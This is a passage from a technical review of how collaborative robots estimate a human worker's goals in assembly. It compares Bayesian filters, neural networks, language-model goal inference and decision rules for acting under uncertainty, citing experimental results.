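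A program can also learn the permissible orders of steps from demonstrations. In *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026), a system predicted the next step in taking apart a workstation with 76% accuracy after one expert demonstration and 84% after several. Some uncertainty will remain with any method. *IMPACT* (2026), which introduces a set of recordings of power-tool assembly, attributes the limit on forecasting to the many paths a worker can take, not to the capacity of the models. In the toy task, no network could predict which toy a person intended to build while they were still assembling the base the toys share.

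### How a network classifies a reach

A *recurrent network* processes readings in order and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it revises with each new reading. The most common type is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It learns from its training data how much of the old state to keep, which κ controls in a Bayesian filter.

A *transformer* processes a whole stretch of readings together and calculates how much weight each reading should give to every other. This lets it connect events that are far apart in time. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) gives the example of an early shift in gaze and a later peak in force.

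Both types can output a positive number for each possible goal, with the numbers adding up to 1. The network is trained on recordings labelled with the correct goal. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the number the network gave to that goal. The penalty is 0.7 if p is 0.5 but 4.6 if p is 0.01, so training discourages confident mistakes.

A designer can make the network predict intention earlier or more accurately, but usually not both. Training it on incomplete reaches helps it predict early. Giving more weight to errors near the end of a reach favours accuracy at that stage. After training, the designer can require a higher predicted probability before the robot acts.

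A network can predict intention more accurately when it receives less of the movement data. *Early Prediction of Human Intention For Human-Robot Collaboration Using Transformer Network* (2023) and its journal version used a hidden Markov model to find the moment when a reach became clearly directed at one target. Networks given only the data before that moment were more accurate than networks given the whole reach, by 2% for a transformer and 6% for an LSTM that processes the data forwards and backwards.

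### Copper rings in four slots

*Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks* (Mavsar, Simonič and Ude, 2025) tested both types of network on a task from car starter production. A person and a robot pick up copper rings and place them in four slots, and either may use any slot. The robot has to predict which slot the person is heading for and choose another.

The researchers recorded 215 reaches with one depth camera. Software located the tip of the index finger in each frame, and the networks received the fingertip's three-dimensional path so far, whatever its length. They output a probability for each slot 15 times a second. The researchers divided the recordings at random into training, validation and test sets, and did this five times. They then added altered copies with different start points, end points, durations and noise, which gave 890 training, 300 validation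 and 235 test paths for each division.

The LSTM was the most accurate. After 40% of the movement it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After 70% it reached 92%, and by the end nearly 100%. The researchers' own transformer was slightly less accurate, perhaps because transformers usually need more data. An existing transformer designed for gaze data did worse than the LSTM, by 23% at the 70% mark and 9% at the end.

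The timing matters more than the final accuracy, because by the end of the reach the chosen slot is obvious. In Rekik and colleagues' cell, a reach took 1.24 seconds on average, so a prediction at the 70% mark would leave the robot less than 0.4 seconds. Their system made its prediction sooner, after 0.43 seconds on average, and made no false predictions in live tests, although their LSTM was only about 89% accurate on recorded data. The program waited for a high, stable probability before it gave a prediction. Their targets were also separate bins, while the four slots were side by side in one mould, and this probably made more difference than the design of the network.

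In the assembly test, a Franka Emika arm and a person placed rings at the same time. If the network predicted that the person was heading for the robot's slot or the one next to it, the robot switched to the farthest slot. This rule makes some prediction errors harmless, because confusing two neighbouring slots often leads to the same response. The arm also slowed when the person's hand came within 30 cm and stopped at 5 cm.

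Mavsar and colleagues conclude that the system improved efficiency and safety, but they give no completion times, conflict counts or comparison with a robot that didn't predict. The test therefore shows only that the parts work together. The robot also acted on the most probable slot even if it was only slightly more likely than the others, and its own arm could block the camera's view of the hand.

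### Predicting mistakes when the order is free

The strongest 2026 result for assembly in a free order comes from a tangram puzzle, with no robot involved. In *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), people arranged seven pieces into figures such as a fox or a swan. The system divides each figure into two parts, such as head and body, and tracks how many pieces of each shape each part still needs. One network identifies which part each placed piece belongs to, another forecasts the next second of a moving piece's path, and a third estimates where that piece will end up. The system gives a warning if that part of the figure has no room for the piece.

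The first network was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a Bayesian method that combined the piece's location with the shapes of its neighbours. The tangram network classifies pieces by where they are now and doesn't depend on a learned sequence, so a new order has little effect on its accuracy. This explains the apparent conflict with Fant-Male and Pieters, whose LSTM did badly when the order varied.

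Predicting where a moving piece would go was much harder. In recordings of 20 new participants, the system predicted 77% of mistakes at least 0.44 seconds ahead, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. The recordings contained 96 mistakes, so it gave about 74 correct warnings and 90 false ones. Its F1 score was still 0.57, well above the best alternatives' 0.38, and fell only to 0.51 on figures left out of the training data.

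These imperfect warnings still helped. Participants made 0.90 mistakes per puzzle with them, 1.95 with warnings after the event and 4.90 with none. A false warning distracts a person for a moment, but a robot arm that acted on the same predictions would make a wrong movement more often than a right one.

### Network or filter?

A Bayesian filter can work with very little data. Huang and colleagues set their filter by hand, and Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues learned their probabilities from 20 recorded reaches. The networks for the copper rings and the computer housing each needed 200 or more, for only four targets. Recording that many reaches takes perhaps an afternoon, which is reasonable for a job that will run for a year but not for one that changes every week.

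A filter is also easier to adapt when the parts are moved, because an engineer can enter the new positions. A network that has learned the paths to four particular slots needs new recordings, or at least a new test. Rekik and colleagues' network is valid only for a worker standing in one place, and they warn that its predictions may be wrong for someone at another side of the table.

New workers are a problem for both, but a network may learn the habits of the people it was trained on. Liu, Dong and colleagues used recordings of the same five people for training and testing, so their 92% result is weak evidence of how well the network would work with a sixth person. Mavsar and colleagues divided their recordings at random, so the same person could appear in both sets. *SUBTA* (2026), on assembly by remote-controlled robot arms, uses a better test that leaves one person at a time out of the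 training data and then tests on that person. Its networks predicted the overall task more accurately than the next short action.

A robot that acts only when a prediction's probability is high enough also needs those probabilities to be *calibrated*, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The tangram system warned only when its network gave a destination a probability of at least 0.55, yet fewer than half the warnings were right. Errors elsewhere in the system may partly explain this, but Mokhtar and colleagues also gave rare destinations extra weight in training, which tends to inflate the probabilities the network gives them. Filters can be badly calibrated too, because errors in successive frames are often related.

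A filter's errors are easier to diagnose than a neural network's. An engineer can check whether the goal's position, the assumed noise or κ caused the error, while a network's weights have no such plain meaning. But networks can learn curved reaches and combinations of signals that nobody knows how to write down. The two also work well together. Trombetta and colleagues used small networks to model how a hand approaches each goal and a filter to maintain the belief, and the tangram system checks its networks' predictions against an explicit rule about which pieces fit. For a bench where the layout changes often, a combination like this looks more practical than a single large network.

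### What the training data leaves out

Several research groups have published recordings of assembly work so that others don't have to collect all their own data. *QUB-PHEO* (Adebayo, McLoone and Dessing, 2024) describes one of the largest sets. Pairs of people did assembly tasks in front of five cameras, with one person in each pair playing the robot. Using a human stand-in avoids the limits of current robots, but people may behave differently with a partner who understands them than with a machine.

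InHARD is another large dataset, covering industrial actions. Orsag, Stipancic and Koren (2023), in *Towards a Safe Human–Robot Collaboration Using Information on Human Worker Activity*, trained an LSTM on it and reached 91–93% accuracy, but they used only four of its 14 action types and tested the system only in simulation.

| Dataset | Contents | Main gap for estimating intention |
|---|---|---|
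| QUB-PHEO | 70 people, 36 hours, 36 types of subtask | A person stands in for the robot |
| HA4M | 217 assemblies of a gear train by 41 people | Little variation in the order |
| IKEA ASM | Furniture assembly with corrections and repeated steps | No ready record of which step the worker has reached |
| InHARD | 4,804 samples of 14 industrial actions | Broad labels such as "picking left" |
| *IMPACT* | Power-tool assembly with errors and recovery | Covers a single workflow |
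| TanCRAFT | 152 tangram sessions, 8 hours | No robot and no industrial parts |

Training labels usually record what a person did, not what the person meant to do at each moment. In the copper-ring recordings, each reach has one label, the slot where the ring ended up. If someone started towards slot 1 and then chose slot 4, the whole path would be labelled as a reach for slot 4. A network trained only on direct reaches gets no examples of a change of mind, so it may handle one as badly as a filter with κ set to 1. Rekik and colleagues list hesitation and backtracking among the causes of their network's errors. Researchers could record changes of mind by signalling a new target partway through a reach and labelling the moment of the switch.

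## What can a robot do when the worker's goal is not on its list?

All the filters described so far, and all networks trained on fixed labels, choose from a list of goals written beforehand. The connector robot's list has six goals, and their probabilities must add up to 100% even when the worker is doing something that isn't on the list.

### How a screwdriver becomes connector 3

Suppose a filter lists only connectors 1, 2 and 3 and starts by giving each the same probability. The worker reaches past connector 3 for a screwdriver, which isn't on the list. Each new wrist position has a likelihood of 0.1 for connector 1, 0.1 for connector 2 and 0.2 for connector 3. The likelihood for the screwdriver would be 0.6 if the filter included it.

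No listed goal fits the reach well, but connector 3 fits it twice as well as either of the others. With κ = 0.99, the belief in connector 3 rises to 50% after one reading and 93% after five (a sixth of a second at 30 updates a second), then levels off at 99%. A worker who really was heading for connector 3 might produce likelihoods of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and the beliefs would be the same, because dividing by the total removes the information about how well the goals fit overall. Requiring a higher probability before the robot acts therefore doesn't help it tell the two cases apart.

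A designer can add "other" as a fourth entry. It needs a likelihood too, and since nobody knows where an unlisted goal might be, the simplest choice is one fixed value for every movement. The same five readings then give these beliefs:

| Likelihood of "other" | Belief in connector 3 | Belief in "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 93% | – |
| 0.15 | 76% | 19% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 87% |

At 0.15, the filter still classifies the reach for the screwdriver as a reach for connector 3. At 0.30, it classifies this reach correctly but misclassifies some reaches that are for connector 3. For example, if a worker has to reach around the arm and each reading fits connector 3 at only 0.25, the filter classifies the reach as "other".

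A well-chosen value stops the robot from helping with the wrong part and prompts it to wait or ask. But it doesn't show what the worker wants or where the hand will stop, and it misses unlisted goals that look like listed ones. For example, if the worker goes to connector 3 to wipe off grease, the movement fully matches the listed goal of reaching connector 3.

### Rewriting the list at every step

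Instead of a fixed list, a robot can use one that a large language model rewrites as the work goes on. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this in a household task, cooking, with a method they call BALI. The person states a loose preference, such as wanting a sweet, healthy breakfast, and then takes turns with the robot. At each turn, the program goes through three steps:

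1. **Generate.** It condenses the preference and the actions so far into one sentence. A language model then proposes goals that fit, for example fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait.
2. **Score.** A language model rates how well each goal matches the actions and the preference, which gives the probabilities. Goals that no longer fit drop out, and new ones come in.
3. **Plan.** The program looks a few actions ahead and gives each possible action a the score S(a) = Σ w_g·F_g(a) + Σ w_l·F_l(a). F_g(a) is the action's relevance to goal g, F_l(a) its relevance to preference l, and the w's are weights. The robot takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total.

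Within each turn, the program can still consider only the goals on its list. If the language model leaves out the right goal, the program divides the probability among wrong ones, as with the screwdriver, but it can try again after the person's next action.

The robot can also ask. It measures its uncertainty as *entropy*, H = −Σ p(g)·log p(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and log n when n goals are equally likely. It asks a question when

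H > C(t) · log n

C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Dividing both sides by log n shows that the robot asks when its remaining uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds C(t).

At the start of the connector example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.40 each to connectors 1 and 2 on the left and 0.10 each to connectors 3 and 4 on the right. The entropy of this belief is 1.19, or 86% of the maximum of 1.39. If C starts at 1 after a question and falls by 0.05 per turn, the robot asks again after three turns, when C is 0.85.

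To choose a question, the program estimates how much the answer would reduce the entropy. Suppose connectors 1 and 3 are in the front row and 2 and 4 in the back. Asking "front or back?" reduces it by 0.69, but "left or right?" only by 0.50, because the robot already considers the left more likely. BALI simplifies this calculation by treating all answers as equally likely, which can overrate a poor question. "Is it connector 4?" would reduce the entropy by only 0.33 on average, since the answer is probably no. When yes and no are treated as equally likely, the calculated reduction is 0.71, the highest of the three questions.

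Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions of about 23 steps each, without giving the robot the list of 30 recipes.

| Method | Mistaken steps per session | Right goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 49.8% |
| Dialogue alone | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% |

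Without questions, BALI identified the goal hardly more often than the dialogue method but made about a third as many mistakes, probably because its planning step favours actions that suit several goals. Questions mainly improved the identification of the goal, but added about two interruptions per session. A larger model reduced the mistakes further, to 3.1. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 7% of a session, which is impossible if, as also reported, the robot was wrong at more than a fifth of the steps.

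A complete list is still better where one exists. When the researchers gave the small-model version all 30 recipes, its mistakes fell from 4.1 to 1.6. Adding many recorded ways of making each recipe reduced them to zero. The test was also easier because the simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their goal.

In three trials with a real arm, the robot's partners were members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They described their actions aloud, so the robot did not have to recognise the actions from video. In one trial the robot started blending before all the ingredients had arrived, and in another it wrongly poured oil into a bowl.

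### Spoken corrections at the assembly bench

An assembly worker may also want something that no designer would list, such as having the robot hold a part slightly further to the left. In *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models*, Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026) let the worker tell the robot what they want. Their humanoid robot either holds an aluminium frame while a person attaches a bracket or hands the person one of six screwdrivers. A *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, interprets requests such as "Take a bigger one".

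For the frame, the program generates 100 possible grasps and discards those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach. The model chooses from the roughly 15 that remain. The worker can therefore phrase the request freely, but the arm can only move to places for which the planner has found a clear path.

Before the robot moves, a semantic check tests whether the chosen grasp matches the instruction, for example whether it is further left. After the movement, a physical check compares images from before and after to see whether the movement worked. If either check fails, the model gets the reason and chooses again, up to a limit of three failures.

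On the real robot, 10 of 15 adjustments to the frame succeeded, as did all eight initial choices of screwdriver and six of eight corrections. In most of the failures, the movement had succeeded but the physical check recorded it as failed, because the arm hid part of the frame or the screwdriver's white handle blended into the background.

A simulated test of 100 adjustments shows how much the physical check matters. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the success rate was 94% without checks, 100% with the semantic check alone and 72% when the physical check was added. With a faster but less accurate model, using both checks raised the rate from 87% to 94%. These results support Huang and colleagues' assumption that a robot cannot reliably tell whether its own push has failed.

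### Reading the structure instead of the person

Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, track what has been built instead of estimating what the person intends. Their example is a timber wall frame with 27 parts. The program converts the design drawing into a table that lists each part's position, neighbours and weight, and which parts have to go in before it. It reduces the camera image to rectangles, and a vision-language model matches these to the parts in the table. A second model removes rectangles that come from clutter.

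Ten fixed rules then correct the result. For example, they remove a horizontal beam from the list of installed parts if the studs that should support it are missing. The output is two lists, one of installed parts and one of uninstalled parts, which anyone can check against the wall.

If these sets differ from what the robots' own work should have produced, a person has probably stepped in. The planner then works out which parts can go in next and changes as few of the robots' assignments as possible. It doesn't need a list of human goals, but it can respond only after the person has finished a step. Its list of parts is also fixed, so it leaves out anything that isn't in the drawing, such as a temporary brace.

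Chen and Deng tested the image step on 400 real images. GPT-5, the best model overall, was right 95% of the time on an uncluttered indoor wall and 98% on a cluttered one, where the rules helped most. Its accuracy fell to 83% outdoors, where shadows broke the parts into fragments, and to 81% on a wall of a different shape. The paper's main reported accuracy of 97% therefore matches only the indoor tests of the first wall. Comparing the photograph directly with the drawing was 49% to 60% accurate.

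The researchers tested the planning step only in simulation, with 100 runs per condition. When simulated people added or removed parts at random, the planner kept every assignment that was still possible.

### Making people show what they want

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* keeps the closed list but tries to find the right entry sooner. For each goal, the robot has a collection of n ways to reach it. The likelihood of an action a is its average probability over all of them:

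P(a | g) = (1/n) · Σ πᵢ(a)

Here πᵢ(a) is the probability of the action if the person is following method i. Bayes' rule then updates the belief as usual.

Suppose salad and stew are equally likely. If the person fetches a spoon, which is equally common in both recipes, the robot's belief in salad stays at 50%. If the person puts kale into the bowl, which is the next step in 90% of the salad methods but only 10% of the stew methods, that belief rises to 90%. The researchers call a state like this, where different goals require different next actions, a *critical decision point*.

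The robot plans up to four actions ahead and looks for steps that suit many goals and lead to a critical decision point. In the kale example, it fetches the remaining ingredients that both recipes need and leaves the bowl and the pan alone. The person then has to make the choice that reveals the recipe.

In simulated cooking, this method added an average of 0.7 unnecessary steps to recipes of about 19 steps, compared with 7 to 11 for three other methods. With a real robot arm and one of the researchers as the partner, it added one unnecessary step to a smoothie and three to a parfait, while the other methods added between seven and ten. In one error, it fetched berries for a parfait that needed only nuts and chocolate.

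If the true goal is missing from the list, this method could make things worse, because the robot would steer the person towards choosing between two wrong goals. The method also assumes that people take turns, make no mistakes and never change their goal, which excludes most of what makes assembly unstructured.

Probing a worker like this near machinery seems harmless when the robot fetches a shared part first, since the work needs the part anyway and the arm can keep its usual distance. The researchers' other experiment is more worrying as a model for factories. Two small wheeled robots played hide-and-seek, with a person steering the hider. The seeker first showed itself to make the hider dodge, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went. With this strategy, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average in the real-world trials. The two simpler strategies took 24 and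 39 steps longer.

At a workbench, the equivalent would be an arm that moves towards people to see whether they pull away. This would deliberately create the same hazard that arises when a robot wrongly detects cooperation. A startled worker could also knock into something, and the robot could mistake a lack of reaction for consent. A robot might reasonably choose whichever useful task would reveal more about the worker's goal, but it should ask the worker directly if it needs an answer.

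Even gentle steering could annoy people. The car workers Weiss and Huber interviewed already disliked having a robot determine their work. The tests give no evidence of whether steering would annoy people, because the human partners were either simulated or researchers.

### Help from a change on the table, or from habit

A robot can also offer help without being asked, by looking at what the person has just done. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a camera detects when someone has changed something on the table and the scene has settled. A vision-language model receives images from before and after the change and chooses whether the robot should pick up an object, place it or wait.

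In the test, a tabletop puzzle, a person laid out a sum with number blocks and the robot had to add the answer. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials where the right block was available, and in the remaining trial it knocked into neighbouring blocks. In 20 trials where no block was right, it correctly waited only 12 times. In most of the other eight, it tried to tidy up the blocks.

The same group extended the test to 120 events in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026). The robot completed sums, sorted fruit and vegetables, and moved a potato to the cutting board when someone put down a peeler. It responded appropriately in 95% of events, counting those where it asked a useful question. All six failures were in the sorting task, where it sometimes chose the right item but put it outside the mat. When the program queried the model every two seconds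 instead of after each completed change, the rate of appropriate responses fell to 27.5%, because the images often showed an unfinished action.

The option to wait works much like an "other" category and has a similar weakness. In 60 further events where no action was right, the robot waited 46 times and acted wrongly 14 times, although its instructions stated that waiting could be correct. When a user also told it explicitly what the task was, it waited only half the time. A shortcut in the program may contribute to these errors. If the model's written reasoning settles on the same object three times in a row, the program ends the reasoning and removes the option to wait. Liu and colleagues had good reason to include the shortcut, since without it the rate of appropriate responses in the main test fell from 95% to 75.8%.

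Remembering a person's habits can help a robot offer help sooner. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, using a household routine, breakfast at a desk, over five days. The six tasks included bringing cereal, putting away the milk and throwing out a used wipe. The memory is a text that divides the routine into phases and lists the cues for each task in each phase. For example, an empty bowl means "bring cereal" before breakfast and "clear the bowl away" afterwards. At the end of each day, a vision-language model revises the text using the day's video and any feedback.

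On the first day, the robot took about five seconds to predict the right task after help was due. By the fifth day, it took about one second. It also offered unneeded help more often than the methods without memory did. An event-driven method used for comparison rarely predicted any of the six tasks, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers scored every second of video and it makes predictions only when the scene changes.

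A *vision-language-action model* carries out the tasks by turning images and a short command directly into arm movements. Lee and colleagues do not use it to infer what the person needs. They argue that there are too few recordings of robots to train one network to do both jobs well.

In assembly, a robot's memory suits workers who build the same product in their own habitual order, as most of the bookcase builders did. When the breakfast routine changed from cereal to vitamins, one end-of-day update was enough to correct the memory, but a factory may not want a day of wrong help whenever a job changes. Help based on changes in the workspace handles a new order better because it depends on the current scene. Neither method can anticipate a repair that the worker has never done.

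### Too slow for a moving hand

The delays in these tests cover different stages, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Setting | Delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues | Household cooking | 12–14 s | Inference and planning for one step |
| Kato and colleagues | Assembly of a metal frame | About 30 s | From the instruction to the start of the movement |
| Chen and Deng | Timber wall | About 1 ms | Reassigning tasks, without reading the images |
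| Liu and colleagues, 120 events | Number puzzle and kitchen items | 9–11 s | Response to a completed change |
| Lee and colleagues | Household breakfast | About 1 s by day 5 | From when help is due to the right prediction |

In Rekik and colleagues' assembly cell, an average reach took 1.24 seconds. A prediction that takes one second would come when the hand had almost arrived, and in 30 seconds a worker could make about 24 such reaches. Faster models will shorten the delay. In Kato and colleagues' simulation, a model that skipped step-by-step reasoning chose a grasp in 3.6 seconds instead of 17.7, but that is still far too slow to move a robot arm out of the way of a worker's hand.

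Slow inference can still be useful, because a goal often lasts much longer than a single reach. A fast filter could follow the hand 30 times a second, with "other" on its list of goals. If the probability of "other" stayed high for a second or so, a vision-language model could examine the scene and add a new goal and its position, such as the screwdriver at the right of the bench. The filter could then track that goal too. The new goal would come too late for the worker's first reach for the screwdriver, when the robot could only keep clear and rely on the safe control beneath the estimate, but the robot could be ready for the next reach. The researchers who studied critical decision points also suggest using language models to propose goals for their list, but none of these studies tested this combination on a moving hand.

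## How should a robot act on a guess that may be wrong?

A robot that estimates an 85% probability that the worker wants a part held can hold it, wait, or ask. The best choice depends on that probability and on what happens if the guess is right or wrong.

Suppose a correct offer of help saves the worker 5 seconds, and a wrong one costs 45 because the worker has to push the arm away and start the step again. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the probability that the worker wants help, an offer saves 5p − 45(1 − p) seconds on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%. In general, help pays when

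p > cost of a wrong offer ÷ (cost of a wrong offer + saving from a right one)

If a wrong offer wasted only 5 seconds, the threshold would fall to 50%. The connector robot approaches a hand when the probability of cooperation is above 90%, which makes sense if the harm from a mistaken approach is nine times the benefit of a correct one.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the robot is right just 70% of the time when its program outputs 90%, each offer in this example loses 10 seconds on average.

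If a question takes one second and always gets a correct answer, the robot does better to ask than to do nothing once p, the probability that its guess is right, is above 20%, and better to ask than to act on the guess until p reaches about 98%. When a quick question or a pedal is available, the robot therefore has little reason to act on an estimate unless the estimate is almost certain.

### Why injury is not a cost in seconds

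Suppose a designer treated an injury as equivalent to a million seconds of lost time, and each approach had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury. The risk would then count as one lost second per approach, and a saving of five seconds would outweigh it. The rule would favor these approaches even if the robot made 1,000 a day and injured someone about once in 1,000 working days.

If a robot weighs the risk of injury against the time it saves, a larger penalty for injury only raises the number of saved seconds that would justify one. The person who gets hurt may also not be the one who benefits from the time saved. And a few hundred reaches are too little data to tune a filter that can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

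Safety should therefore be a constraint on the robot's choice of action. The robot considers only actions that are safe for every goal, including goals with almost no probability. From these, it picks the action a with the lowest expected cost, Σ b(g)·C(a, g), where b(g) is the probability it assigns to goal g and C(a, g) is the cost of action a if g is the true goal.

### What a short wait buys

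A probability can cross the threshold and fall back a moment later. Waiting times like the connector robot's, also called *dwell times*, filter out such errors.

Suppose that in one shift workers want help 100 times, and another 20 times a passing hand pushes the probability over the threshold by mistake. These mistakes last 0.2 seconds on average, most of them less and a few much longer (an exponential distribution). With the same savings and costs as before, the shift comes out like this:

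| Dwell time | Mistaken approaches | Time saved over the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −400 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.6 | 376 s |
| 1 s | 0.1 | 394 s |
| 2 s | Almost none | 300 s |

Even a short wait removes most of the mistakes. Waiting longer mainly delays the correct offers, and it doesn't prevent long errors, such as misreading a hand that rests beside the gripper for three seconds while the worker studies a joint.

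The connector robot waits half a second before it approaches a hand, but its check for a mistaken approach, the 2025 verification tree, waits one second before the arm turns back. If an unwanted approach is the worse error, the robot should wait longer before approaching than before turning back.

### Acting before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until one goal is clearly the most likely may be idle for much of the job. If it instead acts on whichever goal is currently most likely, it ignores the others.

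Suppose the arm can press any connector the worker is not using, and connector 2 is the nearest. The table gives invented times for the arm to reach a free connector, assuming the worker's goal becomes clear soon after the arm sets off.

| Worker's goal | Belief | Arm sets off for connector 2 | Arm sets off for connector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector 1 | 45% | 1 s | 2 s |
| Connector 2 | 40% | 5 s | 2 s |
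| Connector 3 | 10% | 1 s | 4 s |
| Connector 4 | 5% | 1 s | 2 s |
| Weighted average | | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |

If the robot commits to the most likely goal, it assumes that the worker is going to connector 1 and heads for connector 2. If it averages over all four goals, it chooses connector 3, because heading for connector 2 carries a 40% chance that the worker will go there too and the arm will have to turn back.

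In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues use this kind of average to steer a robot arm. For each possible small movement a, their program calculates Q(g, a), the cost of the movement plus the remaining cost if goal g were known from then on. It chooses the movement with the smallest Σ b(g)·Q(g, a) and repeats the calculation as the belief b changes. Because the calculation assumes the goal will be known after the next movement, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants.

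In their experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes with a marker. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. The first stamped the boxes in a random order chosen in advance. The second waited until one goal reached 50% probability, then committed to a different box without checking the prediction again. The third used hindsight optimization. The researchers counted a collision whenever the person's and robot's hands came within 8 cm of each other, and left out two participants who did not follow the instructions.

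| | Order set in advance | Commit at 50% | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Time until the robot finished | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

With hindsight optimization, the hands spent no time within 8 cm of each other, compared with 0.44% of the trial (about a quarter of a second) with the version that committed. People also waited less for the robot, 0.46 seconds per trial instead of 1.62 with the preset order. But the whole job took about seven seconds longer than with the preset order, so the shorter wait came from the robot working more slowly. Participants gave lower ratings after trials with a collision, but once the researchers allowed for this, ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly.

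The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from averaging. The version that committed to one goal also ignored everything the person did afterwards, so a robot that committed to the most likely goal but rechecked it 30 times a second might also have avoided most of the collisions.

Averaging can also be unsafe when the goals call for incompatible movements. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blend of two commands can be unsafe even when each command avoids collisions. For example, if one command steers left around a person's arm and the other steers right, their average goes straight at the arm. Guler and colleagues therefore apply their safety check after blending. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study of remote control, the check reduced the time the robot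 spent breaking the safety limit.

A robot can also check whether its uncertainty affects what it should do. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the robot keeps every intention whose predicted probability is above a threshold and plans the best action for each. If the best action is the same for all of them, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. On the connector bench, a robot that couldn't tell whether the worker was heading for connector 1 or 2 could press connector 4 without asking, but it would ask if the worker might want to take hold of the arm.

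Lidard and colleagues use recorded interactions to choose the threshold, to keep the rate of wrong actions below a limit the user sets. Their robots needed 5–30% less human help than the alternatives tested. The limit holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones and people's answers reveal what they want.

### Planning around a worker with no set order

The ribbon task had no rules about which box came first. In most assembly, some steps have to wait for others, and some need two pairs of hands.

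*DECAF* (Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues, 2024) plans the robot's part in building an IKEA chair with someone who chooses their own steps. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the robot's next action for any state of the job. The state includes which steps are finished or have failed, what the worker is doing (if the robot has recognised it) and how long each current action has lasted. The state changes when the worker or the robot finishes an action, when the robot recognises what the worker is doing, or when the worker changes their mind. The program learns from simulated assemblies which choices finish the chair soonest on average.

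In simulation, raising the probability of a change of mind from 10% to 40% lengthened the chair assembly from 135 to 151 time steps. Raising the probability that an action fails by the same amount lengthened it from 149 to 210, so failures slowed the work much more. Giacomuzzo and colleagues give no times for a planner that ignores changes of mind, so it isn't clear how much planning for them helps.

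Only the worker can start a joint action, such as carrying one side of the chair together, so the robot never has to guess whether someone wants physical help. The robot joins in once it has finished its current task.

Ten people then built the chair alone and with a real robot arm. They were faster on average with the robot, but some were surprised that it didn't bring all the screws before moving on to the rails. Its policy accounted only for time.

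### When the person stops fitting the model

All these methods depend on a model of how people move towards their goals. If someone steps around a spill that the robot can't detect, the model may keep predicting a straight path with high confidence.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot estimate how well its model currently fits. They use the Boltzmann model, but instead of fixing its rationality parameter β, the program keeps a belief over about ten values and updates it after each movement u from position x:

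new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) · old b(β)

Fisac and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the model is missing something, though it can also mean that the person is behaving erratically.

Suppose β is either 0, where every movement is equally likely, or 2, where a person heading for goal A steps towards it 98% of the time and away from it 2% of the time. The program starts by giving each value a probability of 50%. After three steps towards A, the probability that β = 2 rises to 88%, and the probability of another step towards A is 93%. If the person then steps away, these probabilities fall to 21% and 60%. The predicted positions spread out, so the robot keeps clear of a larger area.

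The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixing β at 0.05 and at 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the drone with the adaptive method kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that was not on the list, it kept about the same distance as with a fixed β but was several seconds faster.

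The drone could follow a plan if the calculated probability of collision was at most 1%. That limit would be far too high for a factory, since a robot that made one plan a minute, each with a 1% risk, would collide on average once every 100 minutes. The calculation also underestimates the risk, because it uses only the riskiest moment of the plan instead of adding up the risk over time. Ten independent moments with a risk of 0.9% each would give a total risk of 8.6%, but the program would count 0.9%. Fisac and colleagues argue that the risks at successive moments are closely related and that the robot replans constantly, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

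A robot can also respond to low confidence in its model in the opposite way, by taking the lead. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the robot treats low confidence as a sign that the person hasn't decided yet, and picks a goal that should steer them towards an efficient choice. This is reasonable in the paper's test, an on-screen game in which both players knew every goal. On a workbench, a worker reaching for a screwdriver that isn't among the robot's listed goals would look just as undecided, and the robot would take the lead without understanding what the worker wanted.

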